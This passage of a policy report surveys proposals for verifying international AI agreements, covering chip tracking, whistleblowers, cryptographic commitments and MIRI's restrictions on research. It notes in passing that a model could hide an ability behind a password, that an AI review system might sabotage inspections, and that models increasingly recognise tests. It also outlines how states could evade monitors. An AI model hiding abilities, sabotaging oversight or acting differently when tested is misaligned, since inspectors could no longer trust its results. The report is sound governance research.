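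For 1.B, the Verifier runs whatever tests the agreement requires on its own secured chips. For 2.A, the sensors supply the total that the declared jobs must add up to. A secret building won't have these sensors, so for 2.B the Verifier tracks chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. It checks the location and owner of a random sample, with help from cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake.

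The whistleblower layer uses the same mechanism for all four subgoals, but the informants differ. A researcher could recognise a false account of a training run (1.A) or know that a declared model lacks a property the rules require (1.B). A cluster manager could notice undeclared work (2.A). A secret data centre (2.B) needs builders, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and people to handle the contracts, any of whom could report it.

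Baker and colleagues consider that a state might try to silence employees who could report a violation. Encrypted messages offer little protection to an employee whose computer the state has compromised or whose office has a camera. The Prover would therefore have to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the Verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a manager could not tell who had talked. Employees would review the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side could see. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that the declared code differed from the code the team had used.

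Large AI projects involve many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. These lists exclude most of the people who built or supplied the data centres. The numbers come from 2024 or earlier, and Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research could shrink the teams.

Baker and colleagues count satellite images among 15 supplementary mechanisms, not as a layer or part of one, because each of these mechanisms is either too limited to complete any subgoal or easy to evade even when it works as intended. Satellites can help find large buildings for 2.B, but a state can put chips underground or underwater, or divide them among small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance is reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might fail below that. A cluster of 5,000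 chips would be within Baker and colleagues' scope but quite possibly too small for a satellite to identify. Satellite images are still useful because they make cheating harder. For instance, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and their employees could reveal the project.

### The weakest subgoal sets the odds

A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one subgoal and will presumably choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose a regime has the following chances of detecting a serious violation (the numbers are invented):

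| Subgoal | 1.A | 1.B | 2.A | 2.B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The average chance of detection is 0.775, but a well-informed cheat would build a hidden data centre, where the chance is only 0.5. The chance for the whole regime is therefore also 0.5. Even if the Verifier spent heavily to raise 1.A to 0.99, this cheat's chance of being caught would stay the same.

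Adding a second layer might help. If the first layer detects a violation with probability p, and the second catches a share r of the violations that the first one misses, then together they detect

p + (1 − p) × r.

Suppose the second layer also has a 0.5 chance of finding a hidden data centre. If the two layers succeed and fail independently, r is 0.5 and the combined chance is 0.75. The figure for the whole regime also rises to 0.75, because 2.B is still its weakest subgoal. But if both layers fail in the same cases, r is zero and the combined chance stays at 0.5.

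Baker and colleagues present the weakest-link rule as an approximation. A state might accept a greater risk of detection if the safer route were too expensive, and it might combine small violations of several kinds. The rule also assumes that a cheating state knows which subgoal is weakest. They consider keeping some details of the verification system secret to make the weakest subgoal harder to identify, but secrecy would also prevent outsiders from finding flaws before a cheating state does.

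Subgoal 2.B may well be the weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into controlling monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden capacity. They argue that as violations require less compute, finding hidden capacity will become impractical first, because a small cluster fits in an ordinary building and there are many such buildings to search. They write that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. At least hundreds of thousands have no known owner.

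Baker et al. base their ranking on technical feasibility alone. They assume that if monitoring fails, the authorities can switch off a known data centre or stop the production of new chips. A government might well refuse to do either, so the other two parts of the problem could be less secure than they suggest.

The tree shows what a new invention would contribute. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits at the boundary of a data centre and records a hash of all information going in and out. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and check that it fits the declared work. The device is meant for 1.A and 2.A, and they place 2.B entirely outside their project. If hidden data centres were the weakest point of a regime, even a flawless device would not raise the regime's overall chance of detection.

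### How independent are the six layers?

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", and the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how independent they are. Six fully independent layers, each with a 0.5 chance of catching a particular violation, would together catch it about 98% of the time. But if three in ten violations were of a kind that defeats every layer, each layer could still have a 0.5 chance overall, while all six together could catch at most 70% of violations.

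Some of the technical layers share parts. For 1.B, Baker and colleagues name only one off-chip mechanism, evaluation on separate chips, so the network-tap and sensor layers both use it. They suggest adding some variety by giving these tests different content from the on-chip ones. However, if nobody knows how to test for a dangerous ability, a model with that ability will pass all three technical layers.

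Both off-chip layers also need secure computers to analyse what they collect, and a flaw in those computers could disable both. Cankaya and colleagues partly remove this weakness from their own device by using passive optical splitters, which duplicate a light signal without processing it. Each side can then check the traffic with its own equipment, without trusting the other's chips. The design still requires physical monitoring of the data centre and a separate secure facility for the analysis.

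The three personnel-based layers can all fail for a simpler reason. If a government entrusts a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group, its members are less likely to volunteer information, slip up in an interview or spy for another country. Intelligence agencies have other methods, such as intercepting messages, so they may still detect a violation that the other two layers miss. Automation would weaken all three layers by reducing the number of people who know anything about a violation.

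The layers are also connected in a way that helps the Verifier. A state that wants to defeat an on-chip mechanism may need hardware specialists to find a flaw, or factory staff to put an altered design into production. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people inside a chip company would normally know about such a change. Each attempt to evade a technical layer therefore increases the number of people who might reveal it. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would not account for this benefit.

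How much the layers add to one another is least clear for 2.B. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that compliance-locked chips provide only partial redundancy, because the Verifier must first locate the chip factories, and perhaps older clusters too, probably with the help of informants, intelligence and satellites. Chips sold before the agreement would have no such locks unless their owners replaced them, and tracing their ownership would be difficult. If a state builds a hidden cluster from these older chips and keeps the staff small, the Verifier will have to depend mainly on the three personnel-based layers, which a small and loyal staff is best placed to defeat.

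## Schemes organised by development stage and type of agreement: Reuel et al. and Harack et al.

Baker and colleagues use the same four claims for every rule about large-scale AI. In two other schemes, what the Verifier examines depends on the subject of the rule. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, divide AI systems into parts and list the unsolved technical problems for each. Harack and colleagues start with the promises states might make to each other and ask which could be checked. The two publications share several authors, including Reuel, Bucknall and Trager.

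### A grid of targets and capacities

Reuel and colleagues arrange their problems in a grid. The columns are four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The rows are six capacities that people who govern AI need: assessing AI systems, gaining access to them, verifying claims about them, keeping them secure, turning principles into technical requirements, and monitoring the field as a whole. The last two apply to all four targets at once.

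Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. An assessor tries to find out which data a developer used to train a model. A verifier starts from the claim that the developer used a particular dataset and tries to confirm or refute it. The verification row of the grid looks like this:

| Target | What the target includes | Problems listed under verification |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Datasets for training, fine-tuning, retrieval and testing | Training data |
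| Compute | Hardware and computing resources for development and deployment | Chip location; compute workloads |
| Models and algorithms | Software, the theory behind it, model designs and learned weights | Model properties; systems that keep changing; proof of learning |
| Deployment | Real-world use, including outputs and effects | Verifiable audits; AI-generated content |

A developer could show the Verifier a clean dataset but have trained the model on a different one. Reuel and colleagues discuss a protocol, published by Choi and colleagues in 2023 and based on Shavit's work, for proving that certain weights came from certain data. The protocol can miss small amounts of harmful data, which may be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). It does not work when the data is not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where a model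 learns by trial and error. It also requires the Prover to disclose its data, weights and code.

The less familiar compute problems concern groups of chips. A Verifier might want to know that several thousand chips are still in one building and that nobody has resold any of them. One idea is to set a computing puzzle that only a large number of chips in the same place could finish in time. An owner may also need to prove that a large job, such as a climate simulation, had nothing to do with AI. Compute accounting becomes unreliable if legitimate scientific work looks like unexplained chip-hours.

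The strongest evidence about a model would be a mathematical proof that it can't respond in a certain way to certain inputs. Researchers have used such proofs to study small neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, but the methods quickly become too complex for the largest models. Products such as ChatGPT are also difficult to verify this way because they combine several models and filters that the developer keeps changing. Proof of learning is a method for showing that a developer did the computation needed to train a model, for example to settle an ownership dispute, but other researchers have found ways to forge it with little computation.

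The main problem at deployment is verifying that the model answering the public is the one the auditors tested. In one proposal, secure computers issue a certificate for the audited system, and users receive a matching certificate with every answer. If the developer changes anything, the certificates no longer match, as intended. But developers may well update their systems more often than auditors can test them.

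### What changes when the Prover is a state

Reuel and colleagues did not design their grid for treaties. They write mostly about regulators, companies, auditors and customers, and mention international rules only briefly. They say that verifying compute workloads may be particularly useful between countries, where trust is limited. A method that satisfies a domestic regulator could still fail against a state, because the state controls the building being inspected, its staff and the police.

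A more important gap is that every problem in the verification row starts with a model, chip, job or piece of content that the Verifier already knows about. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the row mainly covers whether declarations are true and whether declared models and data have the right properties. It contains nothing on how to find an undeclared data centre. Even the chip-location problem starts with chips that somebody has sold and wants to trace.

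Some of what a treaty would need appears outside the verification row. Detecting a training run spread over many small clusters comes under assessment, tamper-resistant hardware under security, and supply-chain mapping under monitoring. The verification row includes the detection of AI-generated images and text, which would do little to show whether a state was obeying a limit on training.

The grid also covers research less than the heading "models and algorithms" suggests. This target officially includes the theory behind AI systems, but the verification problems listed for it concern existing systems, not what researchers are trying to invent. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that all of their problems can be solved or that every tool would be desirable. They warn, for example, that governments could misuse hardware monitoring to watch people who have legitimate reasons to use powerful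 chips.

### Why the agreement has to come first

Harack and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a verification mechanism without knowing which agreement it is for. For example, parties that want to slow the general pace of AI development might accept a system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's AI hardware. If they wanted to prevent a single secret project, the same gap could make the system worthless.

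Earlier arms control treaties show a similar contrast. States demanded near-certain verification before they concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention, and working it out took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security.

The acceptable amount of intrusion varies too. A company might let a rival government know where its chips are, but an army that depends on those chips probably wouldn't. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's study notes that a scheme reasonable for aggregate road-traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

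Harack and colleagues leave out agreements about beliefs or intentions, which nobody can observe, and agreements that are trivial to check, such as a promise to pay money into an account. They sort the rest into five families according to what a Verifier would need.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Tell another state about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
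| Transfer resources | Give another state AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Combine resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect an AI emergency in computations and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate: data centres | Apply shared rules to AI development and use | No | Yes |
| Regulate: weapons | Apply shared rules to AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

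The political limits in the first two families concern what happens after the transfer. A state that gives away chips can confirm that they arrived, but it must also decide whether it can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Better technology reduces this risk only slightly. Pooling is easier because the members run a joint institution, which normally lets them see where their contributions go. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent in which states pooled resources close to their core interests.

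The favourable assessment of pooling probably does not apply to every agreement in that family. One of them would allow states to pursue the most dangerous kinds of AI only in a single shared project. Members could watch that project fairly easily, but they would also have to establish that nobody was running another one. A joint institution does not solve this, which is the same problem of hidden capacity.

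Emergency preparation and regulation are harder because a state must make credible claims about rules that apply to computations. In both cases the Verifier needs to know what the chips did, which outside monitoring can't reliably reveal.

These verdicts are informed judgements that Harack and colleagues based on a literature review and informal discussions across disciplines, without attaching probabilities. The "five years" is also conditional on serious effort, so publishing a plan is not enough to start the period. Nine months later, Harack (2026) still wrote in *AI Verification* only that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets.

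### The components of a verification system

Harack and colleagues also survey the parts from which states could assemble a system.

| Component | What it can contribute | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Controls on staff, interviews, protected reporting and inspectors | The Prover can keep people who witnessed a violation away from the Verifier |
| Digital systems | Cryptography, chip registers, licences and signed records of computation | Nobody knows how to inspect an advanced chip fully without destroying it |
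| Electrical infrastructure | A comparison of the declared power grid with the Verifier's own estimates, to find missing data centres | Either side might learn secrets from the comparison |
| Institutions | Access to internal communications, incident reports and regulatory records | The Prover may keep a second, secret set |
| Enclosures | A monitored boundary around a group of chips or a whole data centre | Repairs may require an inspector |

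Most of these components are mechanisms rather than targets. Staff can be either, because an agreement might restrict what they do or use them as witnesses or inspectors. Harack and colleagues give staff a supporting role in high-stakes agreements, and expect attached devices to be quicker to introduce than new functions on chips.

Enclosures are the most distinctive part of the inventory. The smallest that Harack and colleagues examine in detail is a "pod" of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. A boundary around the pod lets the Verifier check what goes in and out, even if the Verifier does not trust the chips inside. They also consider data centres in shipping containers. An army could have these containers inspected and sealed, then move them to a secret location while sensors inside continued to report.

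A Verifier might even be able to work out the location from the sensors, by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and seeing exactly when each container registered it. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding, less precise sensors and tight control of the data, but they call the whole proposal highly speculative.

### How the choice of stage changes the evidence

An agreement can apply when a developer trains a model, when it fine-tunes the model (adjusts its behaviour with further training), or when somebody runs the finished model. Different organisations may carry out these stages, so the choice of stage also determines who pays for compliance.

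Suppose states want to stop AI from helping criminals break into computers. If the rule applies to training, the Verifier examines the data and code used in each large run, or tests the resulting model for hacking skills. There are relatively few such runs to check. But a security specialist and a criminal can ask the model the same question about a software flaw, and the question alone doesn't show which of them is asking. A rule on training would therefore have to remove the skill for both or leave it for both.

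A rule on use could treat them differently. The Verifier would then need evidence about who asked, in what setting, and how the system responded. It would have to deal with a vast number of conversations containing users' private information, instead of a limited number of training runs. The agreement's purpose is the same, but the verification target has moved from training data and model capabilities to deployment.

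Harack and colleagues generally prefer to govern the earlier stages, because controls on chips or training affect everything that follows and remain useful even if nobody can predict how people will use AI. They also draw on the argument that states can make more durable agreements about the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than about power itself, such as tanks. They accept that early controls are too blunt to solve every problem.

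A check at one development stage can help verify a rule about another. If a rule bans certain training data, the Verifier can later test the finished model for abilities that it could have learned only from that data. However, a developer might build a model that hides an ability until somebody enters a password, so passing the test would not prove that the developer followed the rule.

Some forms of enforcement also change what there is to verify. If chips work at full capacity only with a valid licence, much of the checking takes place before the computation. For checks after the computation, the Verifier generally wants to act quickly so that a violation can't continue for long, while the Prover may prefer to wait until its secrets are less valuable.

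### Four pessimistic assumptions

To avoid a scheme that works only in convenient conditions, Harack and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The Verifier therefore has to cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same number of chips can produce much more capable models.
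- Armies, intelligence agencies and other secretive institutions will use AI for sensitive work.
- Future treaties may need to regulate even that work in detail, so the parties can't solve the problem by exempting it.

A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work when the technology or the politics is more favourable. The first two are a problem for any approach that ignores small clusters, including the one Baker and colleagues propose. The last two rule out letting foreign inspectors read the code directly, one of Scher and Thiergart's options.

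Harack and colleagues are less pessimistic about political will, which they say their predictions require. They also rely on computer security that did not exist when they wrote. They say no civilian AI data centre was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that standard would take years. A scheme that is sound in principle under all four assumptions can still fail if one side breaks into the equipment.

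### Checking secrets without reading them

Their main proposal for regulation depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is usually a hash, like the one Shavit uses to identify weights without revealing them, but here it can stand for any file. If the file is x and the hash function is H, the commitment is

c = H(x).

If the owner later produces a file y, anyone allowed to run the function on it can check whether H(y) = c. If they match, y is almost certainly the original file, because finding a different file with the same hash is extremely difficult.

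A commitment does not show that the file obeys any rule, or that the developer really used it. The scheme supplies both of these missing facts. Imagine an agreement that bans certain biological sequences from training data, prohibits one training method and requires every large model to pass a safety test. The check could proceed as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the Prover's data centre and a second one on neutral territory. They install monitoring so that neither side can alter the hardware or move data across the boundary unnoticed.
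2. The Prover trains its model in its own data centre. While the computation is running, trusted hardware produces commitments to the data, the code and the finished weights. The Verifier receives the commitments but none of the files.
3. The Prover sends encrypted copies of the files to the neutral data centre. The Verifier sends its tests, including the questions it wants to put to the model, and keeps their content secret from the Prover.
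4. The neutral computers decrypt the files internally, calculate their hashes and compare them with the commitments. If the Prover has substituted a clean dataset for the real one, the hashes will differ.
5. The computers search the data for the banned sequences, examine the code for the prohibited method and run the safety test on the model.
6. Both sides learn the results, and the neutral data centre deletes the files in a way that both can confirm.

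The hardware in step 2 connects the files to the actual training run. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to build it. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that hides code and data from the machine's operator and can certify which code ran. The other uses network equipment that logs all traffic for the Prover and sends commitments about that traffic to the Verifier. States could use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems.

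Commitments also let the Prover reveal a small sample instead of everything. Suppose 1% of the committed files break a rule and the Verifier chooses 300 at random. The chance of missing every bad file is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But if only one file in a million is bad, a sample of the same size will almost certainly contain no bad files. Sampling therefore suits rules about the general make-up of a dataset better than a complete ban on a few dangerous items. To check such a ban, the neutral data centre would need to search all of the data.

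Another option is for the hardware to lock the new model with two keys, one from each side, so that the Prover can't use it until the Verifier is satisfied and releases its key. This would give the Verifier some leverage, because a developer that has spent heavily on training would want to resolve any doubts quickly. But a rival government could invent doubts to delay a competitor.

### Where the commitment scheme stops

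The scheme can check only rules that software can apply to digital files. A program can search for a sequence of letters but would have trouble determining whether a model serves peaceful purposes. Harack and colleagues also say the scheme is not sufficient for AI that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send and receive information through them. They note that such systems already existed, so this limitation affects an important part of ordinary AI use.

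Harack and colleagues warn that the tests create a risk for the Prover, because a Verifier could design its questions about a state's power grid so that the answers gave away military secrets. Questions about training data or weights might be misused in the same way. The Prover can ask to inspect the test software, but the Verifier has to keep some of the content secret or the Prover could prepare for it. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which check that a secret test does what its author claims, but concede that these may never be perfect.

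A dishonest Prover could also hide information in the last digits of numbers leaving the data centre, where a monitor would probably mistake it for noise. Or it could do the forbidden work in a hidden data centre, which the scheme does not cover.

Much of the equipment also needs work. Nvidia did not design the confidential-computing feature on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The network version uses mature types of technology, but nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install at scale. Harack and colleagues still list a realistic plan for the neutral data centre as a research task. The "yes" in their table for regulating data centres within five years depends on solving these problems, but not on inventing a wholly new kind of chip.

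### Code in a training run and ideas in a laboratory

Algorithms only partly fit the scheme. When a developer uses an algorithm in a declared run, the Prover can commit to its code like any other file and keep it hidden while the neutral computers test it. Even for this case, Harack and colleagues list methods for checking algorithm code against rules among the areas that need more research.

An agreement might also try to control which algorithms people develop. Harack and colleagues think this would require controls on personnel, and that algorithms may be extremely sensitive information. Personnel controls raise the completeness problem again, because a state will find it very hard to show that it has no undeclared team working on forbidden algorithms. The neutral data centre could help show that a declared model did not use a banned method, but not that nobody was developing one.

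## MIRI's scheme: research as a verification target beside chips

Four months after Harack and colleagues raised the idea of personnel controls, members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that includes them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, but believe it would be technically sufficient if introduced today, a claim they repeat in the version published in conference proceedings (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

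The draft has two main parts, chip controls and research restrictions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, considers how to verify the research restrictions.

### Why restrict research as well as chips

MIRI argues that AI progress comes from compute, algorithms and data. A limit on compute alone would leave algorithms and data free to advance, as Finke also argues. The research pillar also covers data, because the draft includes ways of selecting and generating data among the methods of AI development.

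The next premise concerns speed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leaves those below 10^22 unsupervised. After t years at this rate, matching a model that once took 10^24 FLOP requires only

10^24 / 3^t FLOP.

The training compute needed to match the capability of a model at the original limit drops below 10^22 FLOP after about 4.2 years. A developer could then legally build such a model without monitoring.

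States could lower the limits every year, but consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough for the AI development the limits are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the Transformer alone cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning, the approach behind today's large neural networks, might need far less hardware still.

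MIRI concludes that a lasting halt must include the research itself. It calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" and says it makes an exception only because it sees no other way to prevent superintelligence.

The argument is much stronger for a halt of decades than for a short one. Parties that wanted to slow the largest training runs for two years could tolerate some improvement in algorithms. The argument also depends on how much research needs chips, because chip controls might slow research even without a separate ban. Scher gives evidence on both sides. Researchers developed many recent innovations on small clusters, but engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. He writes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

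### Locating, tracking and monitoring chips

The draft sets four main thresholds, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report of code and data, and approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
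| Keeping chips together or networking them | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared and monitored facilities only |

The ban on new training starts below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine. Further training of existing models has its own limit because 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone could download. States can't realistically stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think they can stop large modifications.

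The cluster threshold of sixteen H100s follows from the FLOP limits. At 50% utilisation with low-precision arithmetic, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. The threshold is far below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues cover. A cheat might try to combine many smaller clusters, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on decentralised training.

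Separate articles of the treaty cover existing chips, new chips and the use of chips. To find existing chips, authorities would require owners to report them and compare the reports with sales records, power consumption and other evidence. Owners could keep their property, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years to find the rest. The two-year allowance is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it into declared facilities.

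One objection to this search is that new chips will soon outnumber the existing ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Monitoring of new chips starts at the factories that make the chips and their high-bandwidth memory, and continues until the chips reach a declared facility. A factory that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's Executive Council could also cap annual production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

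Once the chips are in declared facilities, the Verifier has to tell whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would initially work on site, using cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If these methods did not provide enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might see this as unfair.

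### Which research the draft restricts

The draft names four kinds of restricted research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or much cheaper in compute;
- ways of training models outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international Research Controls division would classify research activities as either controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Scher uses "restricted research" only for prohibited activities, as this report does. The draft leaves most work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robotics for specific tasks, outside both categories.

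A list of approved techniques connects the two pillars. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on this list, and inspectors check the code before the run starts. If they find an unfamiliar method that improves training, it is evidence that somebody has done restricted research, even if the inspectors have never seen the laboratory.

### Twenty-eight mechanisms in four groups

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project with excellent security and possibly its own hidden data centres. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has great expertise but is known to inspectors and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps with ideological motives. Scher expects this third kind to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a fundamentally new approach.

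His catalogue groups the mechanisms by target. An asterisk marks the five entries that he does not consider verification in the traditional sense.

| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public insistence on compliance*; lie detection; sting operations |
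| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers*; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in capability; secure workplaces |
| Use of declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what models read and write; review of training data; monitoring for restricted experiments; chips that run only approved models |
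| Non-proliferation (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research*; preventing its spread*; keeping algorithms and data secret* |

Scher includes the five marked entries because they could still make one party more confident that another is complying. For example, a president who publicly orders officials to report violations may make a secret project harder to staff, even though the order doesn't show rivals that there are no violations.

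Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways to find covert research projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Search warrants are useful because researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments, so an inspector may find records even where there is no unusual hardware. An international judge accepted by the host country could approve each search.

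Scher models surprise searches on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets states demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, although no state has ever used this power. The draft agreement is weaker because it requires consensus in the Executive Council for each such inspection. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratories.

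Declared high-risk organisations would have an AI system check their code, experiment logs and research documents. The system might tell human inspectors only that a file contains a new training algorithm, without showing them the file. The inspectors would still need to know that every relevant file was checked and that nobody had tricked the AI system. The system might also sabotage the process itself. A simpler option is to station auditors permanently inside the organisation, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

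Inspectors can also test an organisation's models. If compute and methods are supposed to be frozen but the models keep improving, something has probably changed. This works even when inspectors know little about how the organisation develops its models, as long as they can access them. However, researchers can't reliably predict capabilities from the resources used in training, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

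One of the mechanisms Scher values most is checking training code on declared chips for new methods. Suppose a secret team tests a new algorithm on a small hidden cluster and then wants to train a large model with it. The cluster is too small for that, so the team rents time in a monitored data centre, where inspectors discover the algorithm. The team can avoid discovery only by finding enough unmonitored chips for the large run.

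Monitoring models' inputs and outputs is meant to catch people using an existing AI system to plan experiments or write research code. AI companies already use automated classifiers to detect other forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. He expects it to be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers check every input and output. Users may also disguise their requests or run the model on chips that nobody monitors.

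**Non-proliferation.** A treaty could try to stop anyone from building AI that can do AI research. Scher's example would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. But evaluators can't yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. As a backup, a treaty could try to keep the weights of capable models from spreading, although company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Keeping today's algorithms secret would mainly slow a covert project at the start, and it wouldn't help anyone tell how far the project had progressed since.

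Scher supports most mechanisms with a precedent from another field. These precedents show that governments have done something similar, but not that the mechanisms would detect AI research. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by his informal judgement of their costs and benefits. The largest group deals with organisations that have declared themselves, so readers can infer little from the catalogue's length about the chance of finding a secret state project.

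### How many researchers matter, and for how long

Monitoring people is practical only if there are few of them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI development. The figures in the draft agreement vary widely depending on who is counted. Publications on six leading models list 2,708 contributors in total. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, after allowing for companies that publish no such list, and they report a common belief that only hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million.

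The lower figures exclude research on chip design and manufacture, which the draft also restricts. For that research, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies as a cheaper alternative to monitoring individuals, arguing that a few rogue engineers would struggle to build a chip factory by themselves.

A ban would presumably discourage many researchers before any inspector interviewed them. Scher informally estimates that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the law.

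Automating AI research could make the number of human researchers largely irrelevant. The draft agreement mainly restricts training, partly because it was not obvious, as of August 2025, that existing AI systems could contribute much to creating superintelligence. In June 2026, Scher wrote that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it.

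Most AI research needs both human experts and compute. Once AI systems can replace the experts, a secret project would need only a capable model and enough compute to run it and test its ideas. Whistleblowers and interviews would become much less useful, as Baker and colleagues also warned, and chips would be the main thing left to monitor. Scher sees an advantage in that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But an AI system is easy to copy and harder to detect than a human researcher, especially if it can run on consumer hardware. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, so the research pillar also depends on solving the problem of hidden capacity.

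### Surveillance, abuse and an unsettled definition

Scher and colleagues themselves raise most of the objections to their plan. Under some versions, researchers would work in secure rooms on monitored devices, without their own phones, and foreign officials would question them about their work and track where they were employed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use such powers for authoritarian ends, but argue that the current path is worse because an aligned superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. They add that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control.

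This reply will persuade only readers who already think that superintelligence may arrive soon and concentrate power. Anyone else will see a definite drawback in the surveillance and only a speculative benefit. The nuclear precedent is also legally unsettled. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Scher and colleagues note that courts have not resolved whether this is constitutional. The government dropped a 1979 case that might have let the Supreme Court decide.

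In 2026, Scher addressed abuse more directly, listing political repression, suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of sensitive information as possible results of using his mechanisms without adequate safeguards. He thinks whistleblower programmes pose little such risk, but says other mechanisms would need extremely careful implementation. He prefers automated reviews partly because they could send only suspicious cases to a human. Inspectors would then read less, but a government could still program the system to look for its critics.

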